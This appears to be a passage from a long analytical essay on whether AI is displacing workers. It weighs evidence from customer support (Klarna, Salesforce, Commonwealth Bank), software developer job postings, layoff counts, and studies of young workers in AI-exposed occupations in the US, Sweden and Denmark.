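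In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said that AI now provides cheap, basic support, while people provide what he calls a VIP experience. Klarna recruits some of its agents from its own customers, who choose their hours much as Uber drivers do. Customer Experience Dive reports that he also said nobody had lost their job in 2024, because the outsourced agents had moved to other clients. Even if those agents kept their jobs, a supplier that suddenly has 700 spare agents doesn't need to recruit as many new ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, notes that Klarna has since deleted its 2024 press release.

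Klarna still plans to shrink its own workforce. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years, so taking four years means it will probably replace about half of those who leave.

Counting Klarna as a case of mass replacement in 2024, or as a case of failure in 2025, would have been a mistake. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) still treats it as a failure, including it among companies that are rehiring because AI disappointed them.

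### Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut 4,000 customer support roles because "I need less heads". Salesforce also said it had reassigned hundreds of the affected workers. It sells AI agents for customer support, so the cuts also advertised its product.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 support jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. The case involved far fewer jobs than Salesforce's 4,000, but it is more informative because someone outside management was able to check the bank's claim against the number of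 calls.

### Counting layoffs blamed on AI

Every month, the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, less than 5% of the total. By June 2026, AI was the most common reason, according to the headline of an Outlook Business article cited in *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

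Since March 2025, the form New York State requires employers to use to give notice of large layoffs has included a box for job losses due to technological innovation or automation. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it.

The two sources disagree partly because employers are addressing different audiences. Blaming AI can impress investors, and it spares a company from admitting that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, wondered whether Klarna had claimed savings partly to look good before it sold shares to the public. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box on a government form, and may face bad publicity or a dispute with a union. Siemiatkowski has said that Klarna's 2024 announcement made people angry.

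SIEPR adds that some companies lay people off to free up money for investment in AI. These layoffs are due to AI in one sense, but AI has not taken over the workers' tasks. Human resources executives say that AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring, which layoff counts don't include.

A rising count may therefore reflect a change in what employers say. Suppose that employers announce a million layoffs, and AI caused 30,000 of them. If employers admit half of those and wrongly blame AI for 3% of the others, the count is

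15,000 + 29,100 = 44,100,

and only about a third of it is correct. If the share wrongly blamed on AI then doubles to 6%, the count rises by 66% to 73,200, although AI has caused no additional layoffs.

Surveys of firms in general, rather than only those making cuts, find that AI has had much less effect on jobs. SIEPR reports that 5% of firms in US Census data said AI had affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

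### Contacts resolved per worker

Support departments already record how many problems they resolve, which is more useful than their managers' explanations. SIEPR describes a study in which an AI assistant helped agents at a large call centre resolve 15% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled did not improve and the quality of their answers fell slightly. A change like that would appear in company records well before it affected headcount.

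The obvious measure, contacts resolved per agent, fails once AI starts answering customers by itself. Suppose that a centre receives 70 easy questions that take an agent five minutes each and 30 hard ones that take 20 minutes. AI then takes over 60 of the easy ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts resolved by people | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes of human work | 950 | 650 |
| Contacts resolved by people, per hour of human work | 6.3 | 3.7 |
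| All contacts resolved, per hour of human work | 6.3 | 9.2 |

The agents appear to have become 42% less productive, even though the centre needs 32% less human work. The better series divides all resolved contacts, including those AI handles, by the hours people work.

It also needs a strict definition of "resolved", such as the customer not coming back with the same problem within a week. Otherwise, a bot that makes people give up will look efficient. Companies' own conversions of conversations into "equivalent agents" are no substitute, because the ratio can change. In 2024, Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations in a month with 700 agents, or about 3,300 per agent. In 2025, according to OODA Loop, Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million a month with about 800 agents, or about 1,600 per agent. The 2025 conversations may have been harder, or Klarna may have counted them differently.

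This series would usually move before headcount. Changes in it would also be easier to attribute to AI, because a recession reduces the number of contacts but doesn't let one person resolve more of them. Headcount would still be needed, because productivity can rise without job losses if customers make more contact. In the example, the centre could keep all its staff if contacts of every kind grew by 46%. The main obstacle is that nobody publishes such figures, though a few large outsourcers could do so for the same clients and types of question each quarter.

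### Support as an early signal

AI reached customer support early, and companies can adjust quickly by cutting orders to suppliers or not replacing people who leave. Revelio's estimates appear about three months after the period they cover, compared with a year or more for some official counts. Changes in support are harder to attribute to AI than changes in translation or illustration. Revelio's comparison with other office work helps, but it can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of simpler self-service, such as an app that lets customers check a payment. A stronger study would compare hiring at similar companies that introduced AI agents at different times.

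Customer support resembles other salaried work more than freelance translation does, so it is a more promising guide to office work in general, but its turnover is unusually high. An employer that loses 40% of its staff each year can shrink by 10% and still hire many people, while one that loses 10% would have to stop hiring to shrink by the same amount. The same loss of work could therefore cause few layoffs in support and many in an occupation with lower turnover. In the US, the decline has also been concentrated among young support workers, so a total for all ages partly hides it.

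The wider labour market may also absorb the job losses, as it did with telephone operators. Revelio followed call-centre workers who changed jobs in middle-income countries and found that half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

Other office work in those countries was still growing in Revelio's latest figures, so the decline in call centres had not spread. A forecaster who expects it to could name a date now, such as the end of 2028, by which office and administrative headcount there should also be lower than a year earlier. If call centres keep shrinking until then but other office work keeps growing, the call-centre decline will have been a false warning of wider office job losses.

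## Software development

Customer support has declined slowly since late 2023. Demand for software developers collapsed earlier, when AI coding tools could do little more than finish a line or a function, and partly recovered once AI could write whole programs. Anyone using developer jobs as a leading indicator has to explain both the collapse and the partial recovery.

Developers use AI more than almost any other workers. In 2024, about 75% of the engineers surveyed by the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz used AI coding tools. In *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, Orosz gives several reasons why coding suits language models. Programming languages are simpler than human ones, the models can learn from huge amounts of good published code, and a developer can quickly find many mistakes by running the program. By mid-2025, 62% of the large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied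 had bought Copilot, usually for most of their technical staff. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin et al., 2026) reports that coding made up a third of sampled use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of AI models.

### Boom and bust

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of active postings, set to 100 in February 2020. For US software developers, the index more than doubled by 2022, then fell to about 65 by February 2025. Gergely Orosz puts the 2022 peak at 3.5 times the 2025 level, or roughly 230. Over the same five years, postings in all occupations rose by 10%. Marketing postings fell by 19% and sales postings by 8%. Accounting postings rose by 24%, although language models can help with much of that work too.

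Technical hiring began to fall too early for AI to have started the decline. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the decline began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates were rising. Even at firms that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Some developers at these firms may have used ChatGPT on their own, but that can hardly explain a fall of a third.

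Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, which can push postings well below their pre-pandemic level. Suppose a company needs 100 developers and 15% leave each year, so it normally advertises 15 jobs a year. During the pandemic it grows to 130. To return to 100 without layoffs, it has to stop hiring for more than a year and a half, even though it needs as many developers as before.

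A US tax rule also made developers more expensive. From 2022, Section 174 of the tax code required companies to deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of immediately. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries had no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of those salaries in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on $900,000, or $189,000. Gergely Orosz argues that the rule does not explain the fall in developer postings. His stronger argument is that postings also fell in Britain and France, where most employers do not pay US tax. He also argues that the rule, which he dates from 2023, came too late, but this argument is weak because Congress had passed the rule in 2017 and companies could plan for it.

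### The rebound

In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that software job postings had risen almost 15% since February 24, 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits programs. Total job postings had fallen 7% over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while total postings were almost exactly back to theirs.

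The 15% depends partly on the starting date. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) gives a reading for February 7, 2025, when the index was falling quickly:

| Date | Index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| February 24, 2025 | about 63 | Implied by the 15% rise |
| December 5, 2025 | 67.4 | FRED |
| February 27, 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
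| May 1, 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 2026 | 72.5 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

Indeed revises the index, so small differences between these readings mean little. But the starting date matters, and the rise is about 10% when measured from February 7 instead of February 24. Annual growth rates also depend on the starting date. Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* put growth over the year to January 23, 2026 at only 0.8%. By April, annual growth was 14%, according to *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing* (Burleigh, 2026). Much of that increase came from measuring against the low point of early 2025. By June 2026 the index had regained only about 6% of what it had lost since the 2022 peak.

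Claude Code is also unlikely to have stopped the fall in postings in the month it came out. Borri and colleagues found that agents, meaning AI that carries out tasks by calling other software, accounted for 3.5% of the text processed on OpenRouter in March 2025. Their share was below 9% that September, then rose to 56% by May 2026. More than half of the recovery in postings came after early December 2025, so agents could have contributed to that part. The immediate tax deduction for domestic research, which Congress restored in July 2025, can't fully explain the recovery either, since software's share of postings rose in most of the large economies Indeed examined, with Germany and France as the exceptions.

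### When exposure changed sign

Indeed Hiring Lab then compared job postings across occupations by their AI exposure. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell more in the more exposed occupations. Between May 2025 and May 2026, postings in the more exposed occupations rebounded more on average, including outside software. Indeed says the relationship appears to have flipped "from job destruction to job creation".

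The second period is the last year of the first, so exposed occupations had recovered only part of their losses. The reversal could have little to do with AI. If higher interest rates hit technology and other office work hardest, their postings would fall furthest and then have the most room to recover. Indeed's comparison has no controls to rule this out. A useful test would check whether more exposed occupations recovered faster than less exposed ones whose postings fell by the same amount between 2022 and 2025.

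Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title, an overlapping group, accounted for 37%. Other developer postings grew too. For example, if half of 100 postings were senior and the total rose to 114, senior postings would have grown from 50 to 60 and the rest from 50 to 54. The increase in AI jobs may include some relabelling, because an employer can rename a developer an "AI engineer" without changing the job much. Posted pay for developers rose by only 2.1% in the year to December 2025, the same as for other workers, so employers were not yet bidding up pay for developers in general.

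The recovery seems to have stopped since. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, reported on November 10 that demand for engineers had stalled. The wider US job market improved in October, according to *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026). In July software postings had been growing faster than total postings. By autumn they may have been growing more slowly, though these figures come from different sources.

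### The European decline

Another November 2026 report appears to contradict Indeed. The credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, a French research group, found a growing shortfall of vacancies in occupations exposed to AI. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes their indicator, AI-LERT, which uses vacancies registered with France's public employment service. It compares vacancy growth since the third quarter of 2022 across occupations in the same sector. By the third quarter of 2026, French vacancies had grown 12.4% less for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, compared with 10.8% less in Germany and 10.2% less in Sweden.

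Differences in period and country explain most of the contradiction. AI-LERT measures the whole change since 2022, and Indeed also found that exposed occupations did worse over that period. AI-LERT covers three European countries, including the two where Indeed found no software rebound. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, likewise lists software developers among the occupations that have lost the largest share of online job adverts since late 2022. The recent trends still differ, since the gap in AI-LERT was widening while exposed US occupations were recovering.

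Even within France, the result depends on which jobs are compared. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that job postings had grown at similar rates since 2018 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. In 2025 postings fell by 16% in the most exposed quartile of occupations, but they also fell in the other three. PwC did not compare jobs within sectors. If exposed jobs are mostly in fast-growing sectors, their postings can keep pace with the national total while falling behind those for other jobs in the same sectors.

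US researchers disagree in a similar way, even when they use the same data. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, New York Fed, 2026) and Dodini and Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Dallas Fed) both use job adverts collected by the company Lightcast and exposure scores from Anthropic. The New York researchers compared exposed occupations with all others and found that the gap in postings had opened before ChatGPT and stopped widening after 2023, whereas a growing effect of AI should have kept widening it. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. For every 10 points of exposure, postings were down 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025, with similar results nationally.

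Comparing jobs within an industry removes the effect of the technology industry's slump, but not the effect of a slump in developer hiring across all industries, including banking and retail. AI-LERT's comparison has the same weakness. However, its researchers found no relationship between exposure and vacancies in France before ChatGPT, which makes an older slump a less likely explanation there. They still say that their results cannot isolate AI's contribution.

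Borri and colleagues used share prices instead of occupational scores. For each of 1,784 listed US companies, they measured how closely the share price followed weekly growth in the use of AI agents. A company scores high if its shares tended to do well when agent use grew quickly, perhaps because investors expected the company to save on labour. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, companies one standard deviation higher on this measure had 4.7% lower growth in job postings over six months. There was no significant relationship before the release. Individual companies' scores are unreliable because each is estimated from only 26 weeks of share prices, but such random errors would normally weaken the result rather than create it.

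This finding is compatible with the rebound on Indeed. Borri and colleagues compared companies with one another, so developer postings could be rising everywhere, but less at the most exposed companies. Unlisted companies, which their study leaves out, could also be doing more of the hiring. Their breakdown by type of job agrees with Indeed's, showing no significant fall in senior postings and little response in postings that asked for AI skills.

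### How cheaper software could create work

Better AI tools could increase demand for developers if demand for software is elastic. Suppose a company's developers spend 200 hours on each new feature and build 100 features a year. AI then halves the time:

| | Features | Hours per feature | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Demand rises by half | 150 | 100 | 15,000 |
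| Demand doubles | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Demand rises two and a half times | 250 | 100 | 25,000 |

Total hours rise only if the company wants more than twice as many features. If the price of a feature also halves, and demand has a constant price elasticity of ε, total hours change by a factor of

2^(ε − 1),

which is above 1 only when ε is above 1.

The requirement is stricter in practice because developers' time is only part of the cost. If it makes up 60% of the price and nothing else gets cheaper, halving it lowers the price by 30%. Demand has to double in response to that cut, which requires an elasticity of about 1.9. Paying for AI makes the price cut smaller and raises the required elasticity further.

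Salesforce is a rough example of the break-even case. Gergely Orosz reports that in early 2025 the company planned to keep the number of engineers flat because AI had made them 30% more productive, while hiring 1,000 more salespeople. If the claim is accurate, Salesforce would produce about 30% more software with the same number of engineers. Orosz suggests that it might be building software faster than it can sell it, so sales could limit its demand for developers. But as with its support cuts, Salesforce has an interest in reporting large gains.

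Copilot could make each developer faster and also lead firms to build more software, and Raymond and Dillon's estimate combines both effects. Technical hiring fell, so any extra demand for software at those firms was too small in the first year to offset the faster work. But Raymond and Dillon studied a tool that mainly suggested code and answered questions. The 2026 rebound could mean that demand responded more strongly to agents, or that firms had finished shedding the people they had hired in the boom.

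Data on output would help distinguish these explanations, as the number of bank branches did for tellers. Lines of code would be a poor measure, because AI can produce code whether anyone wants it or not. The number of features that customers pay for would be better, but no public data series tracks it.

### What a posting measures

The number of active postings depends on how many jobs employers advertise and how long each advert stays up:

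active postings = new postings per month × average months online.

If employers post 1,000 jobs a month and leave each advert up for one month, 1,000 are active at any time. If they start leaving adverts up for 1.15 months, the index rises by 15%, as much as software's whole rebound, even though they are posting no more jobs. This could happen if AI-written applications made it slower to find a suitable candidate. A change in how long adverts stay up probably doesn't explain the earlier fall, because Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical postings without changing how long they stayed online.

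AI has also made it easier to write adverts for jobs that do not exist. A rising share of fake adverts would distort the trend, although a constant share would not. If 10% of 100 adverts are fake, 90 are real. If the total then rises to 115 and the fake share to 22%, about 90 are still real. Indeed's index doesn't show whether a rise comes from real or fake adverts.

Indeed's coverage of job openings can change too. Orosz found only 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed in early 2025, when Microsoft's own site listed more than 1,000 with "software" in their descriptions. Several start-ups' jobs were missing. If technology companies had been leaving Indeed since 2022, the index would exaggerate the fall in openings, and their return would look like a recovery. Indeed also adjusts the index using seasonal patterns from 2017 to 2019, which may no longer fit.

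Comparing postings with the number of developers who start jobs would catch most of these errors. If postings rise but starts do not, the change is probably in how jobs are advertised rather than in demand. Rachitsky also uses data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes among 124 million professionals.

### Software and the five tests

Software development is the clearest case of salaried work that AI reached early. Hiring also adjusts within a year, and Indeed's daily index of job postings provides data unusually quickly.

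The main difficulty is telling whether AI caused a change in employment. Raymond and Dillon show how easily ordinary comparisons can mislead. After ChatGPT's release, hiring at firms that eventually bought Copilot fell 10% relative to other firms, while their technical staff grew 7% by the same comparison. These results seem to conflict on whether AI destroys or creates jobs, but both mostly reflect the earlier hiring boom. These firms had hired unusually fast, so their hiring fell more sharply afterward, but they kept the people they had already hired.

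Software's experience may also be a poor guide to other occupations. A developer can test AI's work within minutes, whereas a lawyer may not discover a badly drafted clause until a dispute years later. Developers can also adapt the tools to their own work, and few other occupations had such an extreme boom before AI arrived. Even within technology, the recovery in job postings was initially narrow. In January 2026, when software postings had levelled out, postings were still 10% lower than a year earlier in data and analytics and 14% lower in IT support.

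A leading indicator also has to change first, and there is little evidence that software did. Other exposed occupations rebounded during the same year, so developer postings did not clearly predict that recovery. The stall Rachitsky reported in November 2026 is a better test. If software leads, postings in other highly exposed occupations should stop growing later, by about the end of 2027. If they stall at the same time as software, developer postings are only a coincident indicator. If they keep growing, the stall was a false alarm.

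## Young workers in exposed occupations

In several of the occupations covered so far, beginners had trouble before anyone else. Clients in China now ask for translators with years of experience, and the decline in American customer support has been concentrated among young workers. An indicator can therefore track one age group across many occupations instead of everyone in one sector. Older workers in the same occupations can serve as a comparison group, because a 24-year-old accountant and a 45-year-old accountant often work for the same employer and go through the same slumps.

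The best-known indicator of this kind comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The sample is full-time employees under 70 at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by the Eloundou exposure score. The most exposed group includes accountants, receptionists, software developers and customer service representatives, while the least exposed includes cleaners, construction labourers and home health aides.

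### The 19% shortfall

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, their employment would stand at 110% of its earlier level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%.

By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a regression and aren't comparable.

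Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Without that growth, the shortfall would be 11%. A hiring boom for home health aides could therefore widen the shortfall even if nothing changed for young accountants.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of widespread job losses. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

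The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern at firms that adopted Copilot.

Software development and customer support both lost a substantial share of their youngest workers. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap, so the result doesn't depend on programmers. Leaving out technology firms reduces the gap by about a seventh.

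If beginners were staying away from exposed occupations, as young men seem to have avoided driving wagons before trucks arrived, employers would probably have to raise their pay. Base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 did grow somewhat faster than for older developers after 2022, but employers may have stopped filling their lowest-paid junior posts, which would raise the average. Across the most exposed occupations as a whole, young workers' base pay has not grown unusually fast, so weak demand for beginners is a likelier explanation than a shortage of applicants.

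The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into those where the AI carries out a task with little human involvement and those where a person uses it to learn, check or improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these automating and complementary uses. In occupations where the automating share was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for people over 40. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Rising interest rates would not obviously produce this difference between automating and complementary use. But the usage records come from one company's customers, and the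 earliest were published in 2025, after much of the decline had happened.

### What a hiring freeze does to a four-year age band

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but others can check their main evidence, a count of more than 238 million US job postings. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March, and ChatGPT was released more than half a year after the peak.

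They also point out that almost half of the decline among young developers and support staff had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies until that August, so few employers could have reorganised their work around it by then. But a hiring slowdown that began in spring 2022 would have started to reduce headcount at about the right time.

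A general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and everybody enters at 22. Employers then hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off. Everyone gets a year older, and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls 25%, from 400 to 300. The 26–30 group loses its oldest workers but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it still has 500. Total employment falls by only 2%, as the oldest workers retire.

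Continuing the example for a few more years separates a temporary freeze from a lasting cut in hiring:

| Years after the change | One-year freeze, then normal hiring | Lasting 20% cut in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −5% |
| 2 | −25% | −10% |
| 3 | −25% | −15% |
| 4 | −25% | −20% |
| 5 | 0% | −20% |

After a temporary freeze, the 22–25 band stays 25% smaller until the missing workers would have turned 26, then recovers. After a lasting cut, the loss grows for four years and then stops. If employers cut hiring by a share *h*, the band has shrunk after *t* years by

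*h* × *t* / 4, for *t* up to 4.

The Stanford shortfall was 15% after 2.7 years and 19% after 3.6 years. A lasting 22% cut in hiring relative to less exposed occupations would have produced shortfalls of about 15% and 20% at those times.

A single hiring freeze in 2022 can't be the whole explanation, because the gap would have stopped growing long before 2025. The growth from 15% to 19% could come from hiring that has been equally weak the whole time, so it doesn't show that AI's effect is getting stronger. If hiring has been equally weak, the gap should level off at around 22% in the coming months. A gap of 25% or more at the end of 2027 would suggest that hiring had fallen further. These figures are a rough guide, since people enter occupations at many ages and often change jobs.

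### Whether exposed jobs are more sensitive to interest rates

The age arithmetic explains the gap only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that it would, because workers in exposed occupations are more often in industries that are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

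In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* by estimating how each occupation's employment had responded to past changes in interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to them and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, controlling for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, at about 18 points.

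This reply is weaker than it looks. The estimates use data from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss what happened to office work in 2022, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same underlying research to support their own view, because it found that interest rate rises hurt workers with easily automated tasks more than others. The better reply is that the gap kept widening until June 2026, even though rates had peaked and then fallen.

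In February Brynjolfsson and colleagues also conceded part of the argument about timing. When they controlled for changes in each firm's overall employment, young workers in exposed jobs fell noticeably behind only in 2024. They concluded that the earlier decline was probably due at least partly to other causes. A 2024 start makes AI a more plausible cause, since companies had much better tools by then. However, in August Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that improvements to their data processing had made these estimates more sensitive to technical choices, which weakens the evidence for a 2024 start.

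### The pandemic, education and national surveys

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Office workers lost fewer jobs than other workers in the pandemic, so relative employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall came before ChatGPT's release and only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

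The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so it did not speed up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have ended at the old level. This is a fair point, but whatever kept the decline going could have been AI or another lasting change, such as remote work.

Education is a bigger problem. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. In the larger sample of firms, which goes back only to 2021, the same control cuts it from 19 points to 6, which is no longer statistically significant.

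The control might remove a real effect of AI, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. It might also remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish with the data because there are few graduate jobs with low exposure to use as a comparison. In the least exposed group, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation.

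Separating graduate from non-graduate jobs gives mixed evidence on whether AI reduced young workers' employment. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell at both higher and lower levels of exposure, which counts against AI as the main cause. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

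This second result also answers an objection in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which notes that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving it. Many receptionists and support agents don't have degrees, so AI could contribute to unemployment in both groups, though so could a general shortage of openings.

The gap is also much smaller in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 13 points less than in the least exposed fifth according to ADP, but only 2 points less according to the American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. In professional, information and financial services the two sources agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the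 survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than the rest. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024 to improve its estimates of immigration, which may explain some of the difference.

The ADP sample also has relatively few small firms and leaves out companies founded after January 2021. If young people who would once have joined a large company now work for start-ups, the Stanford study would record the drop in hiring at large companies but not the new jobs. The indicator is fairly well supported for white-collar industries, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to the whole country.

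### The seven months before ChatGPT in Sweden

Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used this gap to separate the effect of higher rates on job adverts from the effect of AI. A fall caused by higher rates should have begun in April, while one caused by AI could not have appeared before December.

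Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million adverts from Sweden's largest recruitment site. After the rate rise, adverts in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 12% relative to the others. They fell by a further 6% after ChatGPT, but that could easily be chance. This supports Iscenko and Curto Millet's view of job postings, but the result depends on how exposure is measured. Those figures use a Swedish index that covers a wider range of AI abilities than the Eloundou scores, which the American researchers used. With the Eloundou scores, the fall was about 2% after the rate rise and 9% after ChatGPT. The seven months between the rate rise and ChatGPT provide a good basis for a test, but the results so far haven't settled the question.

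The employment results from Lodefalk and colleagues look more like Stanford's. They used monthly tax records covering every employee in Sweden to compare more and less exposed jobs within the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs hardly changed relative to other jobs until the end of 2023. It was then about 3% lower in early 2024 and 5.5% lower in early 2025, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%.

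This timing is less reliable because occupation records end in 2023. For later months, Lodefalk and colleagues assigned each person their last recorded occupation. A student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 would still count as a shop worker. They argue that such errors would make the measured decline too small, but the errors seem more likely to make it too large, because the new programmer is missing from the exposed group. People without a recorded occupation are excluded, and their share rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

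The unadjusted figures also suggest a problem, because they show a 44% fall in young workers in the most exposed Swedish jobs by early 2025, about four times the US decline. The result should become much clearer once researchers can add the occupations recorded for 2024 and 2025. Lodefalk and colleagues also cite a Finnish study that applied Stanford's method to national records and found no decline among young workers.

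### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

Most of these studies measure how exposed an occupation is but not whether a particular employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about this in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and accounting.

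Young workers lost ground in several of these occupations in Denmark too. Their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a level of around 8%. But workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots did not reduce their share of young workers more than other workplaces did. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an additional fall of more than about 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, their adoption can explain at most

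0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

of the 0.6-point decline, or a little under a quarter.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, at least for the first two years, but it has three gaps. The data end in December 2024, before most companies used AI agents. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbot use had used chatbots at work anyway, so the comparison group included AI users. And if employers everywhere hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect.

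Evidence from other countries is less reassuring. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025), a review by one of the Stanford researchers, contrasts the Danish result with a US study in which firms employed fewer young workers after adopting AI. But those firms already differed somewhat from others beforehand, and the study identified adopters from their job adverts, which miss firms that simply buy chatbots. Raymond and Dillon's study avoids most of these problems and found a fall in hiring. It covered big multinationals buying a specialised coding tool, though, so its result and the Danish one can both be right.

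### Hiring records at the US Census Bureau

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employers to their employees, which avoids the doubts about which firms use ADP. The data are broken down by industry and state but not occupation, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same company are counted as equally exposed.

In the most exposed fifth of these industry and state groups, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment dropped by 12% over the next ten quarters, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer young people worked there. The rate is hires divided by employment, so when employment is 12% lower, employers can hire 12% fewer people and still have the same rate.

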